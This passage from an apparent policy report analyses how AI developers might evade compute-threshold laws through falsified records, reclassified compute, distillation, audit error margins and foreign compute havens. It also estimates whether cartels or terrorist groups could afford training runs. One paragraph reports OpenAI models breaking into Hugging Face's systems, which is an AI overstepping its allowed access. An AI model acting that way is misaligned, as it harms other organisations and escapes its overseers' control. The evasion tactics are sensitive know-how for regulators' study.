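A firm that evades a disclosure law saves some staff time and keeps its plans from rivals and officials. Secrecy is a real benefit in the EU, where officials may otherwise hear about a large training run before it finishes. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that a model will reach it. But the provider can use the same notice to argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end, so a firm with a good case has little reason to avoid notifying.

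A firm that cheats on a ban, a licence or a compulsory slowdown gains time on its competitors. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish audited accounts of how they use their chips and move compute away from making models more capable. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap on such work from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A company that secretly ignored the cap while its rivals obeyed might gain much of that year, which could be worth more than its entire current business.

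### What the fines amount to

The fines differ enormously. The table applies them to an imaginary firm with an annual turnover of $20 billion.

| Law | Maximum fine | For this firm | Must it state its training compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1–3 million | Not yet |
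| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $600 million | Yes, if the AI Office asks |

The firm would earn back California's maximum fine in less than half an hour. California lawmakers cut that maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York reduced its maximums from $10 million and $30 million. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

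Neither state requires firms to report a compute figure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a firm that releases a model above the threshold to publish the model's release date, languages, intended uses and similar details. Large firms must also publish summaries of their risk assessments. The law forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, and large firms may not make false statements about their compliance with their own safety frameworks. A false compute figure would break these rules only if it misled people about one of those subjects. A firm that pretended all its models were below the threshold would fail to publish several required documents, but even ten violations would cost it at most $10 million.

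The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) adds a filing requirement. Large developers may not develop or operate a model above the threshold in the state without a current disclosure statement giving the firm's identity, addresses, owners and contacts. A firm that fails to file, or to correct false information, is fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The state office in charge can add reporting requirements, so it could ask for compute figures without a new law. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in that state's law every year from 2027 and consider whether outsiders could verify who meets them.

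The EU has much more leverage. The European Commission's *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a provider that negligently or intentionally breaks the rules, or that answers a request with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, as Stan reports, and losing European customers could easily cost a firm more than the fine. The AI Office's first formal requests for information, which Mätzler describes, add to this leverage. Once the office asks directly about compute, a firm can hide a run only by giving a false answer or refusing to reply.

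### Investors, customers and staff

A firm that hides a training run may also deceive its investors. American securities law forbids materially false statements to investors, and a secret breach of a major AI rule could well be material. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces that law, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. An engineer who exposed a large fraud could therefore receive a large award, whereas SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward.

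Customers may react less predictably. A bank or government agency might cancel its contract with a supplier that had lied to a regulator, but many customers would keep using the best model available. If the hidden run produced that model, publicity about the violation might even attract customers.

A large firm would need many of its thousands of employees to carry out a split run. SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The people most likely to notice a hidden run are data-centre engineers, buyers and accountants, who mostly don't fit that definition. They would have to rely on California's older, more general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute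 Negotiations*. In Europe, Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers.

### When cheating would pay

Let G be what a firm gains from cheating if nobody finds out, E the extra cost of concealment, F the fine, L the other losses from exposure, and p the chance of exposure. If exposure also destroys the gain, cheating pays when:

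(1 − p) × G − E > p × (F + L)

The firm breaks even when p = (G − E) / (G + F + L).

Suppose the imaginary firm would gain $20 million by evading a disclosure duty, mostly from the value of keeping its work secret, and $5 billion from a model that a ban would forbid. Splitting a run of 10^26 FLOP across eight sites adds about $70 million to the firm's costs, while falsifying records costs almost nothing. Except where the table gives another figure, being caught costs the firm 1% of turnover, or $200 million, in lost business and legal bills.

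| Rule | Method | Fine and other losses | Cheating pays if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | False records | $1 million (California's fine alone) | 95% |
| Disclosure duty | False records | $201 million (with lost business) | 9% |
| Disclosure duty | False records | $800 million (EU fine and lost business) | 2% |
| Disclosure duty | Hidden split run | Any amount | It never pays |
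| Ban | Hidden split run | $800 million (EU-sized fine and lost business) | 85% |
| Ban | Hidden split run | $20 billion (a year's turnover) | 20% |

Splitting the run costs $70 million, which is enough to rule out a hidden run under a disclosure duty but hardly affects the decision under a ban. In that case, a fine designed for paperwork offences would deter the firm only if it was almost sure to be caught.

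The $5 billion is the least certain assumption. If the forbidden model were worth $500 million, the 85% in the table would fall to 33%. A very profitable model might also tempt a firm to accept far worse odds than any in the table, particularly if its directors believed a rival was cheating too.

The number of people involved matters as much as the fine. At the earlier leak rate of 1 in 1,000 per person per year, the chance of exposure within a year is 20% with about 220 people and 85% with about 1,900. A hidden run across several sites could easily involve a few hundred people. Falsifying a compute total might take ten, which would make the chance only 1%.

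On these numbers, a firm that cared only about money would falsify its records even in the EU. But its expected profit would be about $12 million, which is trivial for a company of this size and a poor reason for a director to risk prosecution. Questions from the AI Office would also raise the chance of exposure well above the 1% from leaks. The calculation suggests that firms are fairly unlikely to evade small disclosure duties by using hidden data centres, but much more likely to do so by falsifying records.

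### Under-reporting without a hidden site

A firm that wants to stay under a compute threshold would probably start by counting less of its work as training. Developers of large models also run experiments, generate artificial training text, and use one model to score the answers of another. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that technical ambiguities about such work create loopholes in laws that rely on thresholds. They propose seven principles for accounting standards, meant to reduce strategic gaming, treat companies consistently and avoid penalising firms for making their models safer. The last aim partly conflicts with the first, because firms have a reason to describe more of their work as safety if safety work doesn't count towards the total.

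Suppose a company uses 8×10^24 FLOP to train a model and 4×10^24 to generate the text it learns from. The model exceeds the EU's threshold only if the second figure is counted. An engineer could defend the lower total in good faith if the rules were unclear, and a regulator who suspected dishonesty would struggle to prove it. The firm would not need to hide any chips or keep inspectors out of its building.

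Distillation makes training compute harder to account for. A firm could train a very large model, never release it, and use its answers to train a small model for sale. The Commission's guidelines count the original model's compute when deciding whether a distilled version is a general-purpose model, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes to an existing model, but it doesn't mention a new model trained on an old one's answers. The firm might therefore release the small model without a transparency report. It would still be subject to the law because it had trained the large model, and if its revenue exceeded $500 million, it would have to report regularly on the risks of using the large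 model internally.

A company can also legally design a model to stay just below a threshold. It might train a smaller model, or use less compute for training and more for reasoning when customers use the model. The EU can still designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. California's law provides no such power, so a company that stays below its threshold has complied.

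Internal models are the most worrying gap, since officials may not know what to ask about. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Andrš, OpenAI reported that a model it used only for internal research had the broadest confirmed role. Gao quotes Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complaining that the EU learned of the incident from a company blog post. OpenAI did disclose the incident, but a company that wanted to conceal an internal model would not need distributed training.

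Cloud monitoring is unlikely to close these gaps. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist are fairly optimistic that cloud providers could notice a customer who splits a training run to avoid regulation. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon own their clouds, so when they train their own models they would be monitoring themselves, and someone else has to check the records.

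### What an audit could miss

Dean and Larsen propose that a company log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would then verify the totals. In their illustrative example, 64% of the compute goes to research and development that makes models more capable and 19% to serving customers. The company would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects, chosen at random from the work it says does not improve capabilities.

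They worry that executives might lie, or that a group inside the company might hide work from its leaders. But they think the most serious misreporting could happen without an explicit lie. A company might use outside chips that its logs don't cover, or classify work that makes its models more capable as something else. They recommend that companies expressly deny doing either, so that a misleading account would become a false statement. They would first put the accounts in the company's SB 53 safety framework, then move them to financial reports or another channel with stronger penalties.

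The second problem is partly how to define capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want categories that still work when companies adjust or rename their projects to escape a limit. They reject the simplest solution, counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work, because it would leave no room for safety research or for serving the public. They would still rather count too much than too little.

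An auditor must also establish that the logs cover all the company's chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, distinguishes this from checking that the chips were used as claimed, and thinks nearly every plan to slow AI development needs both checks. He adds that a firm could also do forbidden research with another company's models, which would not show up as use of its own chips.

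Dean and Larsen argue that extra measures could limit an audit's error to about 6%, even if a company tried hard to deceive the auditors. That would be precise enough to show whether a company had moved most of its compute away from research, but far too imprecise to enforce a training threshold on a very large firm. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, 6% is 60,000 chips, which could perform about 7.6×10^26 FLOP in a year, more than seven times California's threshold. The company could hide that much computation in its own data centres within the audit's margin of error.

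### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's emissions cheating shows that a large company can evade a technical rule without a secret factory. The company submitted every model for approval, but from the 2009 model year it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test and fully applied the pollution controls only then. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

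Outsiders found the discrepancy when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The results came out in 2014. When regulators questioned Volkswagen, it blamed technical faults for more than a year. In August 2015, an employee disobeyed his supervisors and told California officials about the software, according to the statement of facts Volkswagen accepted when it later pleaded guilty. Volkswagen formally admitted the deception in September, while regulators were refusing to approve its next diesel models.

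Volkswagen's punishment was severe. The company pleaded guilty to three felonies in 2017 and paid $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties. It had already agreed to a settlement of up to $14.7 billion, mostly to buy back cars and compensate owners. Its chief executive resigned, two employees went to prison in the United States, and the SEC later sued the company for misleading investors. The total cost exceeded €30 billion, about 15% of one year's revenue. Yet Volkswagen sold more vehicles than any other carmaker in 2016.

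If exposure cost the imaginary AI firm 15% of its turnover, or $3 billion, evading a disclosure duty would almost never pay. Evading a ban with a hidden split run would still pay if the chance of exposure was below 62%. Volkswagen's managers apparently thought the risk of exposure was low, and they were not caught for about six years.

The case also weakens the claim that a large workforce makes secrets impossible to keep. Many people at Volkswagen knew about the software, and American prosecutors said about 40 employees destroyed documents as the investigation approached. No employee is known to have told American regulators about the software before the regulators had strong evidence.

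An AI firm would in one respect be harder to catch than a carmaker, because people can't measure how much compute went into a model by using it, the way they can buy a car and measure its exhaust. Outsiders can estimate the compute from the model's speed, price and abilities, but with a wide margin of error. The public learned from someone at Anthropic that most of the 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP. To check a firm's reported compute independently, regulators need access to its chips, logs or staff.

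### How pending American rules would change the incentives

Three proposals in Congress would bring American law closer to the ban in the table, but none has passed. According to Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in place. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which may improve the chances of new rules, though the president could veto them.

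Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would change the incentives least, because its revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. A firm would still have some reason to hide a model it expected the government to block. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Firms would then gain more from under-reporting, since an honest firm might have to wait while a dishonest one sold its model. But a released model is hard to hide, so a firm would be more likely to misstate what went into it, or to keep it for internal use, than to build secret sites.

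The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would affect both a firm's reward for under-reporting and its risk of being caught. It would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which could make cheating extremely valuable. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. Because the evaluators could question staff and inspect records, they would be much more likely to notice false accounts than an official who only reads reports. They might still miss chips at a site they hadn't been told about. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, which would give a determined firm time to prepare.

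Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that build their successors, and the company already runs a 14-day version internally, according to Parekh. A firm that supports a limit in public may still cheat, but its employees and investors can hold it to what it said.

The White House has so far relied on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported this month that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. These deadlines implement an accord that President Trump signed with companies in September. The accord sets no fine for a firm that breaks its promise, but the firm could be liable under securities law if it told investors that it had complied.

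The effect of audits on under-reporting depends on what the auditors may see. If they review only safety procedures, a firm could satisfy them and still misstate its compute. If they can compare the chips a firm has bought with the jobs in its logs, they could catch a large undeclared run, even if it was spread across several sites. The companies will choose and pay their own auditors, as firms do for financial audits. Enron's auditor was hired this way and approved its accounts for years before the company collapsed in 2001.

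## Countries with weak oversight as hosts for parts of a run

An auditor who counts every chip in a company's own buildings may have no right to enter a data centre the company rents abroad. Kembery fears that easier training will encourage "regulatory flight", in which developers move to countries with looser rules and release models that undermine stricter rules elsewhere. Others can reply that EU law applies to any model sold in the EU, wherever the developer trained it, and that American export law still applies to American chips after they leave the country. The disagreement is about whether any regulator would cover a training run split across borders.

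Distance does little to prevent such a run. In Rahman's model, the delay on a long-distance connection has no significant effect because sending an update takes far longer than a signal's round trip.

### Which countries could be compute havens

A compute haven is a country with a substantial stock of AI chips and few legal obligations for their users. Ten thousand H100-equivalents is a reasonable minimum for that stock, since a customer who rented them all could exceed California's compute threshold within a year.

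Most countries meet the second condition, because few have laws that impose duties based on training compute. Far fewer countries have the chips. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites an Oxford analysis that found data centres suited to advanced AI in only 32 countries. According to the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025.

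The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is probably the strongest candidate. It may import 500,000 advanced American chips a year, a fifth of them for the Abu Dhabi company G42, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. If G42's 100,000 chips were as fast as H100s, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in about a month. But the first shipment arrived only in May 2026, so the current stock may be much smaller.

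Saudi Arabia has a similar agreement with Washington to build large AI data centres. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) attributes the Gulf's appeal partly to cheap energy, local capital and permissive siting rules. These rules govern where a company may build, not what it may train, so their appeal is weak evidence that companies come to escape AI laws.

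Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Some of that money has paid for land and buildings, and some projects are unfinished, so the total does not show how many chips are running. The American government considers Malaysia, like the four other countries singled out in its November rule, unusually likely to let chips be diverted. That judgement is about smuggling, and a country that fails to stop smuggling could still regulate AI training strictly.

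### Conditions attached to American chips

The main evidence against calling the UAE a haven is that the US government decides who there may receive American chips. In July the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE into a country group with favourable export treatment. The licence exceptions still require American approval of each recipient by name, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*, although some press reports described the change as licence-free access. Only G42 and Core42 are on the approved list, and their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau acts, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. AI Spectrum India's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports* reports that G42 has also promised to run its chips under a compliance framework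 that it says meets American guidelines.

These conditions make the UAE a risky place to resell chips or serve a forbidden customer. But they mostly govern who receives and uses the hardware, and the published rules don't limit how much compute goes into a model. An approved company with acceptable customers could probably host a run of 10^26 FLOP without breaking the rules. The United States could add a requirement to report large runs when the approvals are renewed.

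### What a law attaches to

A law can apply to a training run because of where the developer sells the model, who the developer is, where the training takes place, or what hardware it uses.

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models mainly according to where they are offered. It covers any company that offers such a model in the EU, even if its offices and chips are elsewhere, and a company from outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there. A developer can avoid these duties by not offering its model in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company can count as the model's provider under the Commission's guidelines.

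California's SB 53 applies to developers regardless of where their chips are, so a San Francisco company cannot escape its duties under the law by training in Malaysia. California probably cannot enforce the law against a foreign company with no staff, customers or property in the state, because American courts require some connection with the state.

Rules that depend on where training takes place are the easiest to avoid by moving the training elsewhere. For example, the cluster threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty would bind only the countries that joined, although members would try to keep other countries from getting chips.

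American export controls still apply to hardware after it is sold. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule covers later transfers and changes of use, even if the current owner took no part in the original sale. The same rule abolished an export category for model weights that the government had created in January 2025 but never enforced. That category might have complicated a run split between countries, because the sites must repeatedly send each other updates to the weights.

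A government may also have authority over a foreign data centre because one of its own companies runs it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, accounting for 48% of the total investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of investment was 56%. The data end in 2024, before the Gulf agreements, and the researchers could not identify the operator for 36% of the investment. Still, a developer looking for a large data centre abroad may well end up renting from an American company.

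### One run in three countries

Suppose a company rents about 3,300 H100s in each of the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia, and trains one model on all of them for a year. Under Epoch AI's rule for the extra compute that splitting a run requires, the company must perform about 1.24×10^26 FLOP to get 10^26 useful FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $172 million, compared with $139 million at one site. Each country hosts about 4.1×10^25 FLOP, less than half of California's threshold.

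If the company is based in San Francisco and plans to sell the model in Europe, the EU adds the run's three shares together. The run passes 10^25 FLOP after about a month, and the company must notify the Commission within two weeks. The EU's AI Office can question the company and fine it for a false answer, but it cannot order a Malaysian data centre to hand over its logs. California's attorney general can demand records from the company's headquarters.

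If the company is instead based in the UAE and uses the model only internally, California probably has no authority over it. The EU's Act probably does not apply either, unless Andrš's broader reading of it is right.

| Authority | California company selling in the EU | UAE company using the model internally |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can question the company | Probably no authority |
| California's attorney general | Can demand the company's records | Probably no authority |
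| US Commerce Department | Can question chip exporters and licence holders | Can question chip exporters and licence holders |
| UAE government | Can seek records from the local data centre | Can seek records from the data centre and the company |
| Saudi and Malaysian governments | Can seek records from their local data centres | Can seek records from their local data centres |

None of the three host countries appears to have a training threshold, so their governments would have to use general powers, such as those for criminal investigations. The EU and California have thresholds but cannot enter the buildings. They could ask the hosts for help, but treaties on sharing evidence mostly cover criminal cases, and a host may refuse if the conduct is legal there. This makes the California company's run hard to check, even though the law covers it.

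The UAE company's run largely escapes regulators, but it would escape them equally if the company put 8,000 chips in Abu Dhabi and saved the $33 million that splitting costs. Splitting helps mainly if the company fears losing one of its hosts, or if no single host has enough chips to rent. The company could lose a host for reasons unrelated to regulators. In March, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, according to Brookings.

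### Europe's plans for cross-border training

Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) propose in *Pooling Europe's compute*, a RAND study, that Europe prepare to link data centres in several countries so that training runs can be split across them. They count about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation in Europe at the start of 2026, compared with roughly 1.4 million in the United States. The American figure is much lower than Epoch AI's chip counts suggest, so RAND probably used a narrower definition, and the elevenfold gap is more informative than either total.

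Each of Europe's chip clusters is too small to train the most advanced models, but together they could perform about 4×10^26 FLOP in 100 days, before any losses from splitting the run between them. Using smaller sites also lets developers apply for power in several national queues at once and spreads the benefits of hosting among more countries. However, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele acknowledge that distributed training does not give Europe any more chips.

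The proposals include faster permits, better preparation of fibre links, and clearer rules on moving training data between EU countries. They also call for the AI Office to monitor trends in distributed training. They are not a funded programme, but they make a cross-border run look like ordinary industrial policy.

The AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models across all EU member states, so a run within the EU would not escape oversight by being split between countries. The RAND study also predicts that distributed training will make it easier to involve countries outside the EU, where the office has no such power over the training sites.

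### Tax havens and flags of convenience

Envisioning's *AI Regulation Haven* compares countries that host lightly regulated AI to tax havens, because these countries can keep the income while people elsewhere suffer the harm. It leaves open whether international coordination, like the work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on corporate tax avoidance, could stop countries from undercutting each other's rules.

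Tax havens lasted because people could move money cheaply and states could set their own taxes. Secrecy attracted customers, whose fees mattered a great deal to small economies. Pressure on banks eventually achieved more than criticism of governments. Under an American law passed in 2010, foreign banks that refuse to report their American customers can lose 30% of certain payments from the United States. More than 100 countries and territories now automatically exchange bank account information. The EU Tax Observatory, a research group, estimated in 2023 that offshore tax evasion by individuals had fallen by about two-thirds in a decade. It found much less progress against profit shifting by companies, which is often legal.

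Shipowners use a flag of convenience when they register a ship in a country with low fees or light rules and little connection to the owner. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's merchant shipping capacity. The system has lasted because owners only have to move paperwork, and the country of registration has the main authority over a ship on the high seas. A 1986 United Nations convention would have required a closer link between ship and flag, but it never came into force.

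Ports had more success. After the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany in 1978, European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain unsafe ones. Owners could keep their Panamanian flags, but their ships had to pass the inspections to trade with Europe. The inspections have less effect on tankers that carry sanctioned oil between countries outside the scheme.

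Like port inspection, the EU's AI Act makes access to a valuable market conditional on following the rules. It has the same weakness, since a company can avoid the rules by using its model only internally or selling it elsewhere. No system equivalent to the banking rules requires data centres everywhere to report very large training runs to the customer's home government.

Compute havens should be easier to control than tax havens or shipping registries. A small country can open a registry with an office and a few clerks, but a compute haven needs billions of dollars' worth of imported chips and a large power supply. It cannot move them elsewhere when foreign governments complain.

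### How far Washington can press the hosts

Compute havens may be less of a threat than feared because their hosts depend on chips controlled by the United States, which has already started to use this dependence. In its November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new chip licensing requirements and a lower status under American export law.

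Malaysia's response suggests that such pressure works quickly. Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that bankers had already halted about half of the financing deals for upcoming data centres before the rule appeared. After the announcement, the trade minister told data centres to comply. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government planned to notify 117 approved projects of the requirements and was investigating alleged re-exports.

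Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim agreed to the US chip export rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He has an economic reason to resist. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion (roughly $30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and that the rule may endanger projects that rely on Chinese demand.

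American pressure also has limits. A host's existing chips will keep working if Washington cuts off supplies, although they will fall behind newer ones. Brookings warns that hosts could gain leverage if American companies come to depend on data centres that are expensive to relocate. Chinese chipmakers might also offer hosts an alternative to American chips, though they would first need to produce enough good chips to export.

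The United States may not want to use its leverage to enforce training thresholds. It has no federal training threshold, and the November rule is about who uses American chips, not how much training they do. Washington could therefore press Malaysia effectively about Chinese customers while doing nothing about a run that breaks European rules. Tax enforcement was similarly uneven, since the United States demanded information from foreign banks but did not join the system under which most other countries exchange it.

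### Who gains most from a haven

Countries with weak oversight are most useful to companies and funded groups that can sign contracts abroad. A large Californian company selling in Europe gains little from training in one under current law, because its main duties apply wherever it trains. It would gain much more if the United States banned large training runs only on its own territory. A smaller developer with no European customers and no Californian connection could escape most existing duties.

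States have less need for foreign hosts because they can exempt their own projects from oversight. Sanctioned states are an exception, but their companies are the main target of the November rule. A volunteer collective gains little from any one host because its members may already be in dozens of countries.

A funded group could use a front company to rent the chips for 10^24 FLOP from one provider for about $1.4 million. It would not need to split the run unless providers refused large orders or the host began asking questions. Its choice of provider might matter more than its choice of country, because an American-run data centre in a country with weak oversight could still check its customers and answer to the US government.

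## Terrorist, criminal and extremist groups

A front company with $1.4 million to spend on chips could be working for a drug cartel, an insurgent army or a doomsday cult. Researchers disagree about whether such a group could use the chips to train a dangerous model. Kembery worries that marketplaces where strangers rent out spare chips would let malicious groups adapt existing models or train small ones without the authorities noticing. He doubts that these marketplaces would check their customers, because the customers value privacy and could go elsewhere. MIRI was more sceptical in its reply to a commenter who asked about drug cartels.

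Kembery's main example of such a marketplace had 85 Nvidia A100 chips in 2024, which would have taken about three years to perform 10^24 FLOP. A group that needed to train faster would have to rent from an ordinary cloud company, which would require payment and a plausible identity.

### What the groups earn

At its height in 2014, the Islamic State took in up to $1.9 billion, according to *Caliphate in Decline* (2017), a study by ICSR, a research centre at King's College London. Most of the money came from taxing, looting and selling oil from the territory it held. By late 2016 it had lost 62% of its peak territory in Iraq and 30% in Syria, and its income that year was at most $870 million.

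Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement and political party, depends more on a state. American officials estimated in 2018 that Iran gave it about $700 million a year. In November 2025 the US Treasury said Iran had sent it more than $1 billion since January, despite sanctions.

Cartel incomes are harder to estimate. When an American court sentenced Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán of the Sinaloa cartel in 2019, it ordered him to forfeit $12.6 billion, which prosecutors estimated his organisation's drugs had sold for over about 25 years. That is roughly $500 million a year before costs.

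Ransomware groups lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that they took in $1.25 billion in 2023 and about $814 million in 2024. American prosecutors say one group, LockBit, extracted at least $500 million over several years, and that its alleged leader received at least $100 million of it.

Jihadist groups are generally poorer today than the Islamic State was in 2014. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reports that Islamic State Khorasan, the branch in Afghanistan and Central Asia, has about $10 million in savings, some of it in property. JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, is richer. It reportedly received about $50 million in 2025 for releasing a member of a Gulf royal family, according to the UN Security Council's *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026).

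The table compares these sums with the $14 million it would cost to rent chips for an unsplit run of 10^25 FLOP.

| Group | Reported money | Share needed for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Sinaloa cartel under Guzmán | About $500 million a year in sales | 3% |
| Islamic State, 2014 | Up to $1.9 billion in income | 0.7% |
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1995 | Over $1 billion in assets | 1.4% |
| Hezbollah, 2018 | About $700 million a year from Iran | 2% |
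| LockBit's alleged leader | At least $100 million over several years | 14% |
| JNIM, 2025 | One ransom of about $50 million | 28% |
| Islamic State Khorasan | About $10 million in savings | 140% |

Islamic State Khorasan could pay for 10^24 FLOP but not 10^25. The top four groups could afford the $139 million needed for 10^26 FLOP if they could spend their money freely.

### What a group could spend on one project

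Most of the Islamic State's money was already committed. Fortune (2015) reported that its fighters alone could cost it up to $360 million a year. Accounts from its finance office in Deir ez-Zor, a Syrian province with large oil fields, show income of $8.4 million and spending of $5.6 million in one month of 2014–15. Of that spending, 44% went to fighters' pay, 20% to military bases and 18% to public services.

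That still left a surplus of about $2.9 million, enough to rent the chips for two runs of 10^24 FLOP. But almost 45% of the province's income came from confiscating goods and cash, and a group can't seize the same property twice. The group's own claims are less reliable than these accounts. According to City A.M.'s *Islamic State earnings call*, the group announced in January 2015 that it expected a $250 million surplus after spending $2 billion. The implied income is well above ICSR's upper estimate for 2014, and the announcement was partly propaganda.

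The money may also belong to someone other than the people who want the project. A later UN report traced JNIM's $50 million ransom to al-Qaeda's senior leadership, according to FDD's *The UN Monitoring Team's latest report* (2026). LockBit's core team split the takings with the hackers who carried out the attacks, and the hackers usually kept about 80%. A cartel's sales figures include what it pays suppliers, smugglers and corrupt officials.

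Groups' past spending on single projects is a better guide. Al-Qaeda spent $400,000 to $500,000 on the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to the 9/11 Commission. Cartels are thought to spend $1 million to $2 million, about the price of a 10^24 FLOP training run, on a submarine that can carry several tonnes of cocaine. But a submarine can earn back its cost in one voyage, and it is hard to see how a cartel would do the same with a language model.

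The largest sums involve Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to build weapons of mass destruction in the 1990s. Its factory for the nerve agent sarin cost $10 million, according to Crime Library's *False Prophet*, a popular account and therefore a weak source. One of its leaders reportedly went to Russia with a budget of $15 million to look for a nuclear bomb. The $10 million would be about $22 million in today's money, which would pay for a training run of 10^25 FLOP even if the group split the run across eight sites.

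RAND's $1 million ceiling for criminal and terrorist operations looks sensible for most groups but far too low for a few. Almost none of these groups could afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and most couldn't afford one of 10^25. But a determined group could afford to train a model that broke the limit in MIRI's treaty.

### Why Aum Shinrikyo mostly failed

Aum had resources that should make a weapons programme succeed. Laser Wars' *A Japanese Doomsday Cult’s Secret Search for Laser Weapons* reports that it had more than $1 billion in assets and over 300 scientists and engineers, many from leading Japanese universities. It owned about two dozen properties in Japan. After its candidates lost badly in the 1990 parliamentary election, its leader, Shoko Asahara, decided that the cult should bring about the apocalypse he had been predicting.

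The cult Aum Shinrikyo began with germ weapons. The best evidence about them comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), which is based on interviews with former members, some of them on death row. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that study, describes a long series of failures. The cult made an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin. Mice given the liquid stayed healthy, and a member who fell into a tank of it nearly drowned but showed no sign of poisoning. The cult sprayed it around Tokyo anyway, and nobody seems to have fallen ill.

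A later attempt with anthrax also harmed nobody, because the cult had obtained a harmless vaccine strain. The cult had avoided the laboratories that supply such organisms, presumably because investigators might trace an order. The man in charge had studied viruses, not bacteria, and lacked practical experience with the organisms he was trying to grow.

The cult had more success with sarin, which its members used to kill seven people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and at least 12 on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its expensive factory could in theory have produced thousands of kilograms of sarin a year, but an accident had shut it down, and the cult had failed to recruit Russian weapons engineers to help restart it.

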